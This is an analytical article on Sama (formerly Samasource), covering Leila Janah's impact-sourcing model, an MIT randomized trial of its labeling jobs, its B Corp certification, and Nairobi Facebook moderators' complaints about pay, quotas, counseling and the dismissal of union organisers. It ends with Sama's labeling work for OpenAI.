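# Sama, Leila Janah's impact-sourcing model and the claims of African content moderators

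## Janah's idea and how Samasource worked, 2008 to 2018

Sama, which traded as Samasource until early 2021, is an outsourcing company that the American entrepreneur Leila Janah founded in 2008 to lift people out of poverty through paid computer work. In February 2022 some of its workers in Nairobi accused it of exploiting them, describing low pay, mental trauma and managers who broke up an attempt to form a union (Perrigo, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, 2022). Sama disputed the description and said it paid its moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage.

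The company has sold two main kinds of work. Data labeling, or annotation, means marking images, video or text so that an AI system can learn from them. For example, a worker outlines every car, person and road sign in a photograph of a street. Software trained on millions of these photographs can then pick out those objects unaided in a self-driving car. Content moderation means reviewing users' posts and deciding which break a platform's rules. Samasource began moderating content for Facebook in 2019.

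Both kinds of work reach Nairobi through business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, which do office or digital work for other companies. American and European businesses first sent such work to cheaper parts of their own countries. By the early 2000s, better communications let them send it to India and the Philippines, as Muldoon, Cant and colleagues recount in *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023). Impact sourcing is outsourcing in which the firm deliberately hires people who are poor or shut out of formal jobs.

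### From a Mumbai call center to a nonprofit

Janah, who died in 2020, was the daughter of Indian immigrants and went to high school in California. At 17 she went to teach English in a village in Ghana. One pupil, a ten-year-old whose mother could not afford treatment for his eye condition, stayed after class to talk about Chinua Achebe's novels. In her 2018 essay *From New York to Mumbai*, Janah credits him with ending her belief that poor people had not worked hard enough.

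Janah studied African development at Harvard and worked for a while at the World Bank, where she thought the staff were too remote from the people they meant to help. She then became a management consultant, and her first client was an Indian outsourcing company. At its call center in Mumbai, she met employees who commuted from Dharavi, one of South Asia's biggest slums. Many were the first in their families to work in an office, she told Noguera in a 2008 interview, *Harnessing the World's Untapped Talent through Responsible Outsourcing*. They were not typical of the industry's workers. Daily Maverick later quoted her asking why 12,000 poor people in Ghana or rural India could not do this work if 12,000 middle-class people could do it out of Bombay.

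Janah first planned a brokerage for small outsourcing firms. On vacation in Kenya in November 2006, she met owners of such firms, who told her that they had bandwidth, staff and capital but could not afford to keep flying to the United States to find clients. She started Market for Change in 2007 to find clients for them. GSVC's *Market for Change* (2007), her pitch to business students on the Global Social Venture Competition's blog, proposed fair-trade standards for small outsourcing firms and a website that would screen firms against them, hold the client's money in escrow and earn a commission. She wanted to help university graduates, who by her account faced unemployment of over 60% in sub-Saharan Africa, and her plan did not yet include the slum poor.

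By mid-2008 the venture had a new name, Samasource, from the Sanskrit for "equal", and a pilot with seven Kenyan firms. Janah told Noguera that she wanted a nonprofit to run the standards and a for-profit company to run the marketplace. In *Reversing Poverty By Giving People Work* (2018), a talk at Stanford University, she recalled that she pitched every venture capitalist she could find and that all of them turned her down because Kenya then had only satellite internet. Donors were willing to fund her, so she launched a nonprofit in September 2008. Its first delivery center, the company's term for an office where the work is done, was an internet café with four computers. Its first contract was to turn scanned pages into text.

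The Rockefeller Foundation helped turn Janah's idea into a field. She had called it "socially responsible outsourcing" and worked with the foundation on the theory in the late 2000s. In the foundation's *Job Creation Through Building the Field of Impact Sourcing* (2011), the consultancy Monitor Group established the term "impact sourcing" and defined it as employing people at the "base of the pyramid", who live on less than $3,000 a year in local purchasing power and have little chance of lasting work, as the principal workers in outsourcing centers. The foundation then backed the practice through Digital Jobs Africa, an initiative of nearly $100 million, according to Troup, one of the foundation's associate directors.

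Monitor defined impact sourcing broadly enough to include college graduates who lived where jobs were scarce. According to its case study of Samasource, the company was still an intermediary in early 2011, passing work to 16 firms in five countries, and 70% of the workers were university graduates. In Kenya most came from the urban lower middle class. They earned $80 to $280 a month. Monitor already listed content moderation among the services on offer. In her 2017 book, Janah defined impact sourcing as work for "the poorest of the poor", a much narrower group than the one Samasource had begun with.

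### The argument of *Give Work*

Janah's book *Give Work: Reversing Poverty One Job at a Time* and the talks around it argue that poor people lack income above all, and that a job supplies it better than aid does. They also claim that the internet lets jobs reach places without factories, that companies will buy the work because it is good and cheap, and that a first formal job leads to a better one.

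Janah supported her opening claim with the stories of people like Ken Kihara, who left a Kenyan boarding school with top marks, found no office job and went back to the Nairobi slum of Mathare to pick plastic and metal out of junk heaps for about a dollar a day. He had the education that charity usually offers, but no employer. At Stanford, she also argued that rich countries had sent sub-Saharan Africa a trillion dollars of aid in 60 years while the real incomes of its poorest people had stayed flat. This is weak evidence because nobody knows what those incomes would have been without the aid, and some aid pays for things that no household can buy out of a wage, such as a vaccination campaign.

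Janah accepted that cash grants also raise incomes. She thought work was better because it adds stability, community and dignity, and because a government that taxes wages has a reason to answer to its citizens rather than to foreign donors. The effect on earnings can be tested by giving some people jobs and others the same sum in cash. Dignity is harder to measure, and the effect on governments is harder still. Rupa Duttagupta, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, reviewed the book for Finance & Development in *What Works to Lift the Poor* (2017). She admired its evidence but found Janah too quick to reject the alternatives. Duttagupta pointed out that some institutions create jobs, while others create the economic conditions that job creators take for granted.

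Data work needs computers, power and a fast connection, and workers had laid more than 10,000 miles of fiber-optic cable across East Africa in a few years. In Gulu, a town in northern Uganda affected by a 20-year civil war, Samasource welded shipping containers together, put solar panels on the roof and over time employed more than 400 people on image tasks. Janah said in 2018 that the model there was operating profitably. But a grant had paid for the center, even though the model was meant as an alternative to aid. Dennis Shaughnessy, a professor at Northeastern University, mentions in a review of the book that Samasource could not sustain a site in one of Africa's largest refugee camps.

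"Clients pay nothing for the extra benefit of reducing poverty," Janah wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Want to help the poor?*. Monitor had reached much the same view after interviewing 21 customers and their agents. Buyers wanted low cost, good quality and little risk, and valued the social label only once they had those. Impact-sourcing firms typically charged 40% less than an established urban competitor. Samasource's contracts covered its costs for the first time in 2016. Demand was not certain to last, since software had already taken over the transcription Samasource started with. Janah expected labeling to survive for a long time, because each further gain in a self-driving car's accuracy takes more labeled images than the last.

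Most of the promise to workers depended on the final claim, that the first job would be a stepping stone. Janah wrote that employees "often stay only a little more than a year", so the lasting benefit had to come from what they did next. Samasource surveyed them when they joined, after six months, after a year and again three years after they left. These surveys cannot show how much the job helped, because the company chose young people with some schooling at a low point in their earnings, and some of them would have found better work anyway. Measuring the job's effect requires a comparison with similar people who did not get it, which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in a randomized trial that began in 2017.

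### From a client's images to a worker's wage

By 2018 Samasource was running its own delivery centers, with close to 2,000 full-time workers in Kenya, Uganda, India and Haiti. A client, such as a carmaker, came with a large stock of images and a description of what it wanted marked. Samasource broke the project into small steps that a newcomer could learn quickly, an approach Janah called microwork.

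Recruits had to be poor. Their household income averaged around $2 a day, Janah said, and applicants far outnumbered places. In the early days she trained people herself, in the café. Later Samasource taught local community organizations what an image-tagging task requires, let them run the courses and hired from their graduates. Dave Lee saw one of these courses in Kibera, Nairobi's largest slum, for the BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars*. About 25 students were learning to use a keyboard and mouse, which were unfamiliar to people who had used smartphones but not computers. The course had once been free, but attendance was low, and it now cost 500 shillings, or about $5. That was more than two days' income for the households Samasource wanted to reach, so the fee could exclude the poorest applicants.

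Lee also followed Brenda, a 26-year-old single mother from Kibera, to an office where she worked with more than 1,000 colleagues. In an eight-hour shift she loaded images, traced the people, cars, signs and lane markings in each with a mouse, and marked whether the sky was clear or cloudy. A superior checked her work and sent it back if it wasn't good enough. Television screens around the office showed the names of the fastest and most accurate workers, who won shopping vouchers. Off camera, some staff told Lee that pressure to hit targets meant fewer breaks. Lee saw no adequate ergonomic support, and the company said it would work on that.

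The pay was around $9 a day. Samasource aimed at people who had been earning $2 or less from odd or dangerous jobs.

The evidence on how this work affected incomes over time in these years comes mainly from Samasource itself. The company reported that it had hired and trained 14,636 people by September 2017, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*. On average they earned 1.7 times their previous pay while at Samasource, and those who left later earned 3.7 times as much. The company told the BBC that about 84% of former employees had moved into more formal work or higher education.

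These numbers are hard to reconcile. Going from $2 to $9 a day multiplies a person's pay by 4.5, not 1.7. If $9 a day was 1.7 times a worker's earlier pay, that pay was a little over $5. The scorecard may average over countries and years with very different wages, but many recruits may also have been less poor than the $2 figure suggests. At Stanford, Janah put the increase at "nearly 400%", but 3.7 times the old income is an increase of 270%. She also said Samasource had moved 45,000 people out of poverty, about three times the number it had hired. The BBC explained a similar total, almost 50,000, by saying that the company counted the people its workers supported.

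### A living wage, by local standards

Samasource promised a living wage, meaning enough pay for a standard week's work to give a worker and their family a decent standard of living in a given place. It is usually above the legal minimum. The company later used a method named after Richard and Martha Anker, which adds up the local cost of food, water, housing, schooling, health care, transport and clothing, plus an allowance for emergencies. Because these costs are much lower in Nairobi, a living wage there is a small fraction of one in San Francisco.

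Janah defended paying the local rate and not much more. When Lee asked, she agreed that labor in Kenya was cost-effective, but said it was critical not to pay wages that would "distort local labour markets". Substantially higher pay, she said, could raise the price of housing and food in the communities where the workers lived.

The economic argument that higher wages would push up local rents is weak. Samasource employed about a thousand people in Nairobi, where Kibera alone has hundreds of thousands of residents, so it is hard to see how a raise for its workers would affect their neighbors' rents. The worry makes more sense in a town like Gulu, where the company was one of the largest formal employers. Competition was a stronger reason to restrain wages. Muldoon and colleagues observe that small differences in unit cost can move a labeling contract across the world, so a supplier that doubled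 its wages might soon have run out of work.

An obvious objection to Janah's model is that clients may keep most of the gain. Companies send labeling to Nairobi because it costs far less there than in California, and if local living costs set the wage, most of that saving stays with the client however valuable the labels are. As a rough guide to the split, Monitor estimated that the whole field had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2010, of which about $1.2 billion reached workers as income. The rest was not all profit, since it also covered managers, training, connections and backup power. Clients' savings from the lower price are not included in that revenue. A worker on $9 a day can be far better off than before and still receive a small share of what the work is worth to Google or Microsoft, both Samasource clients in 2018. Janah's figures, even if all correct, measure only the workers' gain,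 not how much more the clients could have paid. Her promise that reducing poverty would cost clients nothing gave them no reason to consider paying more.

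## The trial of Sama's jobs, the change to a business and the B Corp label, 2016 to 2025

The best evidence on whether a Samasource job raised a worker's income comes from a randomized trial in Nairobi. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began it with the company in 2017. The trial followed 1,115 young people who had applied for AI 101, the company's ten-day course in digital office work (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*).

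Applicants had to be 18 to 35, with a high school certificate and good English. Their average age was 24, and about 60% were out of work. Households in the control group earned an average of 7,126 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $2.30 a day, which supports Janah's figure of around $2 for the households Samasource hired from. But about 70% of the applicants already had a bank account, so they were not "the poorest of the poor" she wrote about in her book.

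The researchers divided the applicants at random into three groups. The control group of 281 people got nothing and could not apply again for a year or two. The training group of 286 people took the course, but Samasource would not consider them for its own jobs. The referral group of 548 people took the course and Samasource then considered them for a job, though they still had to pass its interviews. The referral group was larger because Samasource won a big contract and, for three months, insisted that every new trainee be eligible for hire. Atkin and colleagues adjusted for the month people enrolled, so the imbalance should not have skewed the results.

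Surveyors phoned the participants at the start, after about 16 months and after about two and a half years. In the main analysis, which economists call intent-to-treat, the researchers counted everyone in the group they had been randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished the course or got a job. This keeps the comparison fair, because the people a company hires are probably more capable or more determined than those it turns down.

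### Earnings after two and a half years

The table gives the control group's averages and how far the other two groups differed from them.

| | Control group | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
| Women's monthly earnings | 10,214 | −100 | +6,146 |
| Men's monthly earnings | 17,219 | +3,753 | +4,398 |
| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point | −10 points |
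| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |

People who received a referral earned 37% more than the control group. Women gained 60% and men 26%, though the men's gain was only borderline statistically significant. Much of this difference comes from women's lower starting point. Even with a referral, women earned slightly less on average than men in the control group.

Most of the extra money came from working longer hours. Earnings rose by 37% and hours by 22%, so average earnings per hour were only about 12% higher than in the control group. Samasource mainly provided steady employment in a city where that is hard to find.

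Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Samasource. If the referral helped only the people who got a job, each of them gained roughly 10,000 shillings a month, about three-quarters of what the average control participant earned. That is a large effect for any employment program, but it is far below the multiples the company had advertised, because earnings rose steeply even without Samasource's help. Members of the control group earned 3,686 shillings a month at the start and 13,440 two and a half years later, a 3.6-fold rise that almost matches the 3.7-fold rise the company had reported for its former employees.

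The trial also gives some support to Janah's claim that the first job leads to a better one. People in the referral group who had worked at Samasource and left were earning about 8,200 shillings a month more than the control group, nearly as large a gain as that of people still there. They were about as likely as the control group to be unemployed, so those who found work must have found well-paid work. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Samasource chose whom to hire, and the employees with the best prospects may have been the ones who left.

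### The job and the course

The course did little by itself. After 16 months the training group was earning slightly less than the control group. The gap was not statistically significant in shillings, but it was on a scale that gives more weight to people who earn little or nothing. By the final survey the training group had caught up, and the table shows no statistically significant differences between it and the control group.

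Atkin and colleagues think the course raised people's hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one, so they turned down other work for a while. Another possible explanation is that the training group was waiting for jobs at Samasource. The researchers had told them they could apply after about a year, but then extended the study and kept them ineligible. If they had been waiting, those whose follow-up call came latest should have given up, found other work and earned more. Their earnings were, if anything, lower. The researchers took this as a reason to reject the explanation, although the difference was too small to prove much.

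So the job, rather than the course, produced the gains. This conclusion is firm for women, who gained a lot with a referral and nothing from training alone, but less firm for men. At 16 months, men with a referral were clearly ahead of men with only the training, but by the end the two groups earned almost the same. When Atkin and colleagues compared everyone with a referral to everyone with only the training, they found a gap in earnings that chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. The gap in unemployment was much clearer. The prospect of a job also made people take the course more seriously, raising attendance by 10 percentage points and completion by 14.

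### Limits of the trial

Samasource supplied the applicants, taught the course and decided whom to hire. Random assignment kept Samasource from picking favorable cases, but the size of the gain depended on how many people the company needed, and it was hiring fast for a large contract during part of the study. A referral would have helped much less in a year with few vacancies.

The 16-month results are also incomplete. Surveyors reached about 91% of the control group but only about 62% of the referral group, because many of its members were at work when surveyors called. This probably made the job look less effective than it was. The surveyors then started calling outside working hours, and in the final round they reached about 85% of both groups.

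About a fifth of the final-round interviews took place after Kenya imposed pandemic restrictions in March 2020, when Samasource's staff could work from home and many other people in Nairobi lost income. Without those interviews, the earnings gain from a referral falls from 37% to 27%. *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center based at MIT, presents the 37% as the main result and treats protection against the pandemic's economic effects as a separate benefit.

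The trial's most important limit for the later dispute is the kind of work it covered. Atkin and colleagues describe the jobs as image tagging, image annotation, data classification and dataset creation for clients such as Google and Walmart. They mention no content moderators. Samasource began moderating for Facebook in 2019, partway through the trial, so a participant could conceivably have ended up doing that work. But the results don't show whether a person is better off after months of watching violent videos.

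A gain over unemployment also does not show that the conditions were fair, even for the labelers. The trial compared Samasource with whatever else its applicants could find, and almost a third of the control group had no work, so any employer that paid regularly would look good by comparison. A worker may be much better off with a job than without it and still be underpaid, overworked or at risk of dismissal for complaining. Judging fairness requires comparing the pay with the cost of living and the value of the work, and looking at hours, contracts, safety and the freedom to organize. In the trial, people with a referral rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale and were more likely to have savings. Those results count against the idea that the labeling jobs left people miserable on average, but they do not show what better terms the company could have afforded.

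### From nonprofit to investors

Samasource's contracts had covered its costs since 2016, but as a nonprofit it could not sell shares, and its competitors were raising large sums to build labeling software. In Salesforce Ventures' *Samasource* (2020), one of the firm's investors recalled that the organization was profitable but short of money for technology. Janah decided in 2018 to turn it into a business and did so in 2019. She told TechCrunch that she had to show investors "this is an investible entity" (*Samasource raises $14.8M for global AI data biz driven from Africa*).

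Ridge Ventures, a venture capital firm, led that $14.8 million round and took a seat on the board. Social Impact Ventures, the Bestseller Foundation, Bluecrest Limited Capital and Salesforce's impact fund also invested. The original nonprofit, now the Leila Janah Foundation, became the largest shareholder, according to Sama's *Our Founder*, though it may not have held a majority. This was meant to keep the social mission in the company's ownership and let the foundation use the proceeds of any success to fund other social enterprises. After Janah's death in January 2020, Wendy Gonzalez, the chief operating officer, took over as chief executive.

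In 2021 Sama raised another $70 million. The lead investor was CDPQ, which manages public pension money in Quebec and had net assets of 390 billion Canadian dollars that June. Sama planned to spend the money on a software platform covering every stage of an AI project and on a research hub in Montreal. Kathleen Walch, an analyst at the research firm Cognilytica, said in TechTarget's *Women-led data labeling AI startup raises $70M in Series B* that other data labeling companies had been raising similar amounts and that Sama needed capital "to continue to be a player".

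The investors repeated the company's inconsistent social claims. Social Impact Ventures (2019) wrote that Samasource had lifted over 10,000 people out of poverty, a year after Janah had put the number at 45,000. CDPQ put it at 56,000 in its announcement and added that an MIT-led trial had validated the program. The trial had measured earnings and employment in one city but had not counted how many people left poverty.

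Muldoon and colleagues, who interviewed Sama's workers in 2023 for the labor research project Fairwork, argue that higher wages or longer contracts leave less for shareholders and risk losing clients to cheaper rivals. They think a labeling company will limit its social impact unless workers, campaigners or regulators push back. They found that some employees' base pay was below the 27,469 shillings a month that Sama had calculated as a living wage in Kenya for 2022. A senior manager told them that everyone reached that amount once benefits and bonuses were included.

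A more favorable reading is that investors who care about the mission will accept lower margins. The foundation's stake and the impact funds among the shareholders make this plausible, but the investors have avoided promising it. Salesforce Ventures argued instead that a living wage gave Samasource better retention and more committed workers than the rest of the industry, so paying well would not require investors to give anything up. CDPQ praised both Sama's fight against poverty and its famous clients, and describes its aim as sustainable long-term returns.

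The wages are consistent with either reading. One of Sama's managers estimated them at 10 to 15% above the market rate, which costs the company some profit, yet for some workers they fell short of Sama's own standard. Pay was also under pressure before the investors arrived, since Janah was defending wages close to the local rate in 2018, when Samasource was still a nonprofit with no shareholders. Competition for clients was probably the bigger constraint on pay throughout, and the investors may have tightened it. Estimating their effect would require Sama's profit margins and the returns its investors expected, and the announcements of the two funding rounds include neither.

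### What the B Corp score measured

B Lab, an American nonprofit, certifies companies as B Corps. Under the system it used for Sama, a company completed a long assessment that scored its governance and its effect on workers, communities, customers and the environment. To be certified, the company needed at least 80 points and had to pass a review of its possible harms, according to Business Today Kenya's *Tech Firm Sama Earns Higher B Corp Certification*. B Lab's *Samara & Co*, a profile of an unrelated company, lists the median score for ordinary businesses that completed the assessment as 50.9. Because the threshold applied to the total, a company could make up for a weak result on workers with a strong one on the environment.

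Samasource earned its first B Corp certification in 2020 with 98.5 points. In its announcement, *From Dreams to Reality*, the company reported doing especially well on workers and community, and presented the certification and the trial together as evidence for its model. It also credited the model with increasing wages fourfold, which the trial does not support. B Lab later put the company on its "Best for the World" list in the workers category. The moderators in Nairobi were already part of the workforce when the company was certified, having started the year before.

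The label also had a financial value. Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit that supports moderators, accused Sama in *Sama’s response to TIME’s exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022) of raising its $70 million "on the back of its 'ethical' reputation". That is partly right. CDPQ cited the B Corp certificate and the hiring model in its announcement, but gave equal attention to Sama's accuracy and its clients. Gonzalez suggested to TechCrunch that being a B Corp had helped to secure CDPQ's money, according to The Hill's *Corporate responsibility group reviewing Facebook contractor’s worker treatment*. The Hill dates the remark to 2019, which must be a mistake, since the investment came in 2021.

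### The complaint and the 2025 recertification

Foxglove complained to B Lab shortly after TIME magazine published the moderators' accounts in February 2022. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Foxglove also questioned how an office that exposed people to post-traumatic stress disorder could meet B Corp standards. That spring, a B Lab analyst told Foxglove that an initial review had begun because the workers' complaints seemed "credible, material and specific". B Lab UK's *Standards, controversial issues and complaints* lists the same three words as the condition for investigating any claim against a B Corp, so the analyst's phrase meant only that the complaints qualified for review.

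Sama answered the accusations in a reply to TIME, republished as *Facebook's contractor's response to allegations of low pay & poor working conditions* (2022), which said that the company was a certified B Corp and that MIT had validated its impact model. Neither point addressed the moderators' claims, because the MIT researchers had studied labeling jobs and B Lab had certified Sama before receiving the complaint. When The Hill asked about the review of the certification, a Sama spokesperson cited the certification again and declined to comment on the review.

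B Lab hoped to finish its review by mid-June 2022, but no outcome has become public. One possible reason is that Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the review. Under B Lab UK's current rules, B Lab generally does not investigate matters pending in court. But B Lab has not said that it dropped the review, and it may have finished without publishing the outcome.

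*Public Complaint Process*, a guide from B Lab's Latin American partner, Sistema B, lists five possible outcomes: B Lab can revoke a company's certificate, suspend it, put the company on probation, require it to disclose the findings, or take no action. Suspension, probation and disclosure require an entry on the company's public B Corp profile, while a company that B Lab clears has nothing to publish. Sama's later recertification makes a lasting revocation very unlikely, but we can't infer from it which of the other outcomes B Lab chose, or whether it reached one at all.

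In June 2025 Sama (2025) announced that it had recertified as a B Corp with 118.4 points, 19.9 more than in 2020. Gonzalez called the certificate "independent proof" that responsible AI can benefit people and the planet. Sama had left content moderation more than two years earlier, so the higher score covers a company that no longer did the work that had prompted the complaint. The announcement gives only the total score, so it is also hard to tell how much of the rise concerns workers. The achievements it lists include mentoring and scholarships, but also a 17.1% cut in carbon emissions and a larger share of renewable electricity.

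B Lab has since replaced its points total with standards that set minimum requirements in each of several areas, including fair work and human rights. In November 2025, B Lab's *Make Business a Force For Good* carried a notice on how companies can certify under the latest version. Sama, which earned its 118.4 points under the old system, will have to meet the fair work requirements to certify under the new one, however well it does on carbon.

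## What moderators and labelers reported, and the exit from moderation, 2019 to 2023

The work behind the B Lab complaint began in early 2019, when Samasource won a contract to moderate Facebook posts from sub-Saharan Africa. Facebook had already hired the company in 2017 to label data, work that employed about 1,500 people, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023), a copy of a Financial Times report. Moderation employed only about 200, but the work was very different from the jobs in the MIT trial.

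Samasource needed speakers of at least 11 African languages, so it advertised across the continent for people willing to move to Nairobi. Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a project in which data workers study their own industry, lists recruits from nine countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Somalia and South Africa. Daniel Motaung, a 27-year-old South African graduate looking for his first job, answered an advertisement for Zulu speakers. The company was now choosing people more for their language than for their poverty. Recruits from abroad depended on it for both their wages and the work permits they needed to stay in Kenya.

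### Fifty seconds a post

Moderators worked in software that Facebook had designed. A clock started with each post, and Samasource's managers expected a decision within about 50 seconds on average, however long the video. Employees told Perrigo, who reported on the office for TIME, that the target varied between 36 and 70 seconds with workload and staffing. At 50 seconds a post, an eight-hour day comes to 576 posts. Moderators also had to be right at least 84% of the time. A senior colleague rechecked some of their decisions, and they lost points even if they removed the right post but gave the wrong reason.

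Many of the posts showed extreme violence or sexual abuse. Facebook let moderators blur a video or play it in black and white, but one avoided these tools because they might make him miss a violation and lose points.

Facebook's guidelines also required moderators to approve a video after watching 15 seconds of it if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked harmless and nobody had flagged a particular moment in it. Perrigo suggests this may be why long videos inciting ethnic violence in Ethiopia stayed online. One two-hour video remained up for at least three months after an Ethiopian group reported it. The rule is a plausible cause, but slow handling of the report would also explain the delay.

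Facebook said in 2018 that its reviewers had no quotas and should take the time they needed. Meta told Perrigo that it asks contractors to encourage reviewers to take that time. Sama did not answer his questions about targets. One moderator said the pressure came from Sama's managers, who would tell him that the client had seen his times. A contractor afraid of losing the work could enforce a quota even if Facebook had not set one.

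### The charges and Sama's replies

For the February 2022 investigation, Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. People with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the interviews cannot show how common each problem was. The documents are stronger evidence, but they mostly concern pay, targets and Motaung's dismissal, so the allegations about recruitment and counseling depend largely on testimony.

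Two days after TIME's article, Sama published *What TIME got wrong* (2022), the first version of the reply that cited the B Corp certificate. The company later expanded and retitled it.

Several moderators said that nobody had warned them what the job involved. Two of them, from different countries, had answered agency advertisements for "call center agents". Motaung thought he would be removing false information, and says he learned what he would be watching only after moving to Kenya and signing a non-disclosure agreement. In the expanded statement, Sama (2022) calls such accounts "completely inaccurate". It says that recruiters showed candidates sample content from the first interview and that the company paid for travel home for anyone who changed their mind. But Sama had also told TIME that it had since made its onboarding more transparent about what new staff should expect. This suggests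 that onboarding was less clear in 2019, when Motaung joined, though it does not show what recruiters had told candidates beforehand.

Sama employed counselors on site, but most of the moderators Perrigo interviewed distrusted them. Moderators were due at least an hour of "wellness breaks" a week, and some said they had to beg for them. A former counselor saw managers repeatedly refuse these requests because of productivity. At least two moderators resigned after doctors diagnosed conditions that included post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and depression. Sama replied that individual counseling was available around the clock, that every moderator had a session with a licensed professional every two weeks, and that it required an hour and a half of meal and wellness breaks a day. Sama was describing what it offered, but the complaint was that managers kept moderators from using it. Sama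 has not published records of how many breaks moderators requested and got, which would help settle the point.

Sama said it capped the moderators' week at 37.4 hours. Moderators told TIME that this counted only time logged in and reviewing posts, and their contracts allowed up to 45 hours without extra pay. In 2019 managers told staff by email to be on duty for the full 45 hours, not including breaks, because of "client demand".

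Moderators' accounts of Sama's conduct during the pandemic were mixed. In 2020 the company housed dozens of them at a country resort where a night cost more than a Kenyan moderator earned in a week. After the office reopened in November 2021, a manager refused sick leave without a note from one of two hospitals. Two employees said some colleagues who could not get to either hospital came to work with symptoms. Sama said it gave unlimited sick days to anyone diagnosed with Covid and provided free transport to the hospitals.

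### The Alliance

In July 2019 Motaung began comparing complaints with moderators who had joined four months earlier. They started a WhatsApp group that soon had more than 100 members. Many members felt that Samasource had hired them under false pretenses. Kenyans objected to earning about 30% less than colleagues from abroad and said they had not received the promised medical insurance. Others resented new compulsory night shifts.

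The group called itself the Alliance. Motaung drafted a petition asking Samasource to double everyone's pay, among other demands, and threatening a strike if managers did not engage with it within seven days. He reasoned that the company could easily replace one moderator but not all of them at once, and that Facebook would notice if they stopped working.

The Alliance presented the petition on July 30. Two executives joined by video from San Francisco. According to people at the meeting, they said that the pay was good for Kenya and that plenty of others wanted the job. Within days, the executives flew to Nairobi and Samasource suspended Motaung, telling him that colleagues had accused him of bullying them into signing.

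One of the executives then met the other participants individually. Two of the most vocal said she hinted that they could be promoted if they persuaded their colleagues to back down. Three others said she told them to leave the Alliance or lose their jobs. She later left the company and declined to comment. Many people withdrew their signatures, the moderators gave up before the seven days had passed, and their pay stayed the same.

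Samasource dismissed Motaung on August 20 for gross misconduct. In the dismissal letter, the company accused him of acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion" and that had put its relationship with Facebook "at great risk". It also mentioned his leading role in the Alliance, which he was then drafting papers to register as a union. He then lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya.

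Sama's main reply was that "there was never a strike". That was true, but Foxglove pointed out that TIME had described only a threatened strike. Sama said its executives had gone to Nairobi to hear employees' concerns and that it had dismissed three people who "violated workplace rules". It did not answer questions about Motaung's case or about intimidation.

The letter shows that Samasource knew Motaung led the Alliance and blamed him for endangering the Facebook contract. It does not establish whether he bullied anyone, which he denies. Kenyan law forbids dismissing someone for past, present or anticipated union membership, so whether the dismissal was legal depends on whether misconduct was the real reason.

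Jason White, another South African member of the Alliance, lost his job about a year later. He had kept asking about tax deductions and work permits, and had emailed a Facebook employee, telling her his pay and asking whether she thought Sama was exploiting its staff. White says that a manager offered him two months' salary to stop discussing conditions and that the company then charged him with unauthorized contact with the client. Sama did not respond to TIME's questions about him.

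### One wage, several yardsticks

The MIT researchers, whose study Sama cites in its defense, put a labeler's average pay at $301 a month including benefits, or about $1.52 an hour over 22 nine-hour days. Perrigo calculated from payslips that a Kenyan moderator took home about $1.46 an hour after tax, and a recruit from abroad about $2.20, thanks to a relocation bonus. Although the MIT figure includes benefits and TIME's leaves out tax, the Kenyan rate that TIME condemned is within a few cents of the labelers' average.

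Two weeks after the article, Sama gave every moderator an extra 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, which TIME reported as a raise of 30 to 50%. The lowest-paid moderators, the Kenyans, must have been earning about 40,000 shillings ($352) a month before tax, or roughly $1.80 an hour. The table compares that earlier pay with four benchmarks.

| Yardstick | Level | Kenyan moderator's pay |
|---|---|---|
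| Minimum wage in the trial report | about $120 a month | 2.9 times as much |
| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | $1.52 an hour | 1.2 times as much |
| Sama's own living wage for Kenya, 2022 | 27,469 shillings a month | 1.5 times as much |
| Typical starting pay of US Facebook moderators | $18 an hour | one-tenth |

Kenya has no universal minimum wage. Sama's claim to pay three times the minimum holds for the figure in the trial report, but the minimum for office workers is much higher. The company also said that it paid moderators twice the living wage. That is consistent with the pay of recruits from abroad, who earned about 60,000 shillings, but consistent with what Kenyans earned before the raise only if benefits made up a large difference.

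The pay comparison with American moderators exaggerates the gap in living standards, since living in Nairobi costs much less. The Nairobi moderators argued that they did the same work and ran the same risk to their health. In 2020, after a lawsuit, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to fund mental health treatment for some of its American moderators.

Facebook's moderation contract with Sama was worth $3.9 million in 2022, according to internal documents that TIME reviewed, or between $15,000 and $19,500 for each of the 200 to 260 moderators. After the raise, a Kenyan moderator earned about $6,900 a year, including a new annual bonus of a month's pay. The rest of the contract money had to cover supervisors, counselors, offices and profit.

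A human resources director told staff that the raise was not a response to the article and that Sama had paid for it by cutting other budgets. He did not indicate that Meta would contribute more. The raise cost about $420,000 a year for 200 moderators, or 11% of the contract, so Sama could have afforded a substantial increase earlier. Motaung welcomed the raise but said it was too low, since the Alliance had asked for double.

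In August 2023 Gonzalez, Sama's chief executive, told the BBC in an interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline that moderators started on about 90,000 shillings a month. That is close to what a recruit from abroad would have earned after the raise, counting the bonus spread over the year, but far above the salaries on the payslips that TIME saw.

### Labeling text for OpenAI

In November 2021 Sama took on labeling work for the American company OpenAI that involved the kind of material Sama's moderators saw. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned to write from an enormous quantity of internet text and could reproduce the violence and bigotry in it. OpenAI wanted a second AI system to detect such language. Perrigo (2023) explained in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that people had to read and label examples to train this system. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT and also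 used the labels to help remove harmful text from training data.

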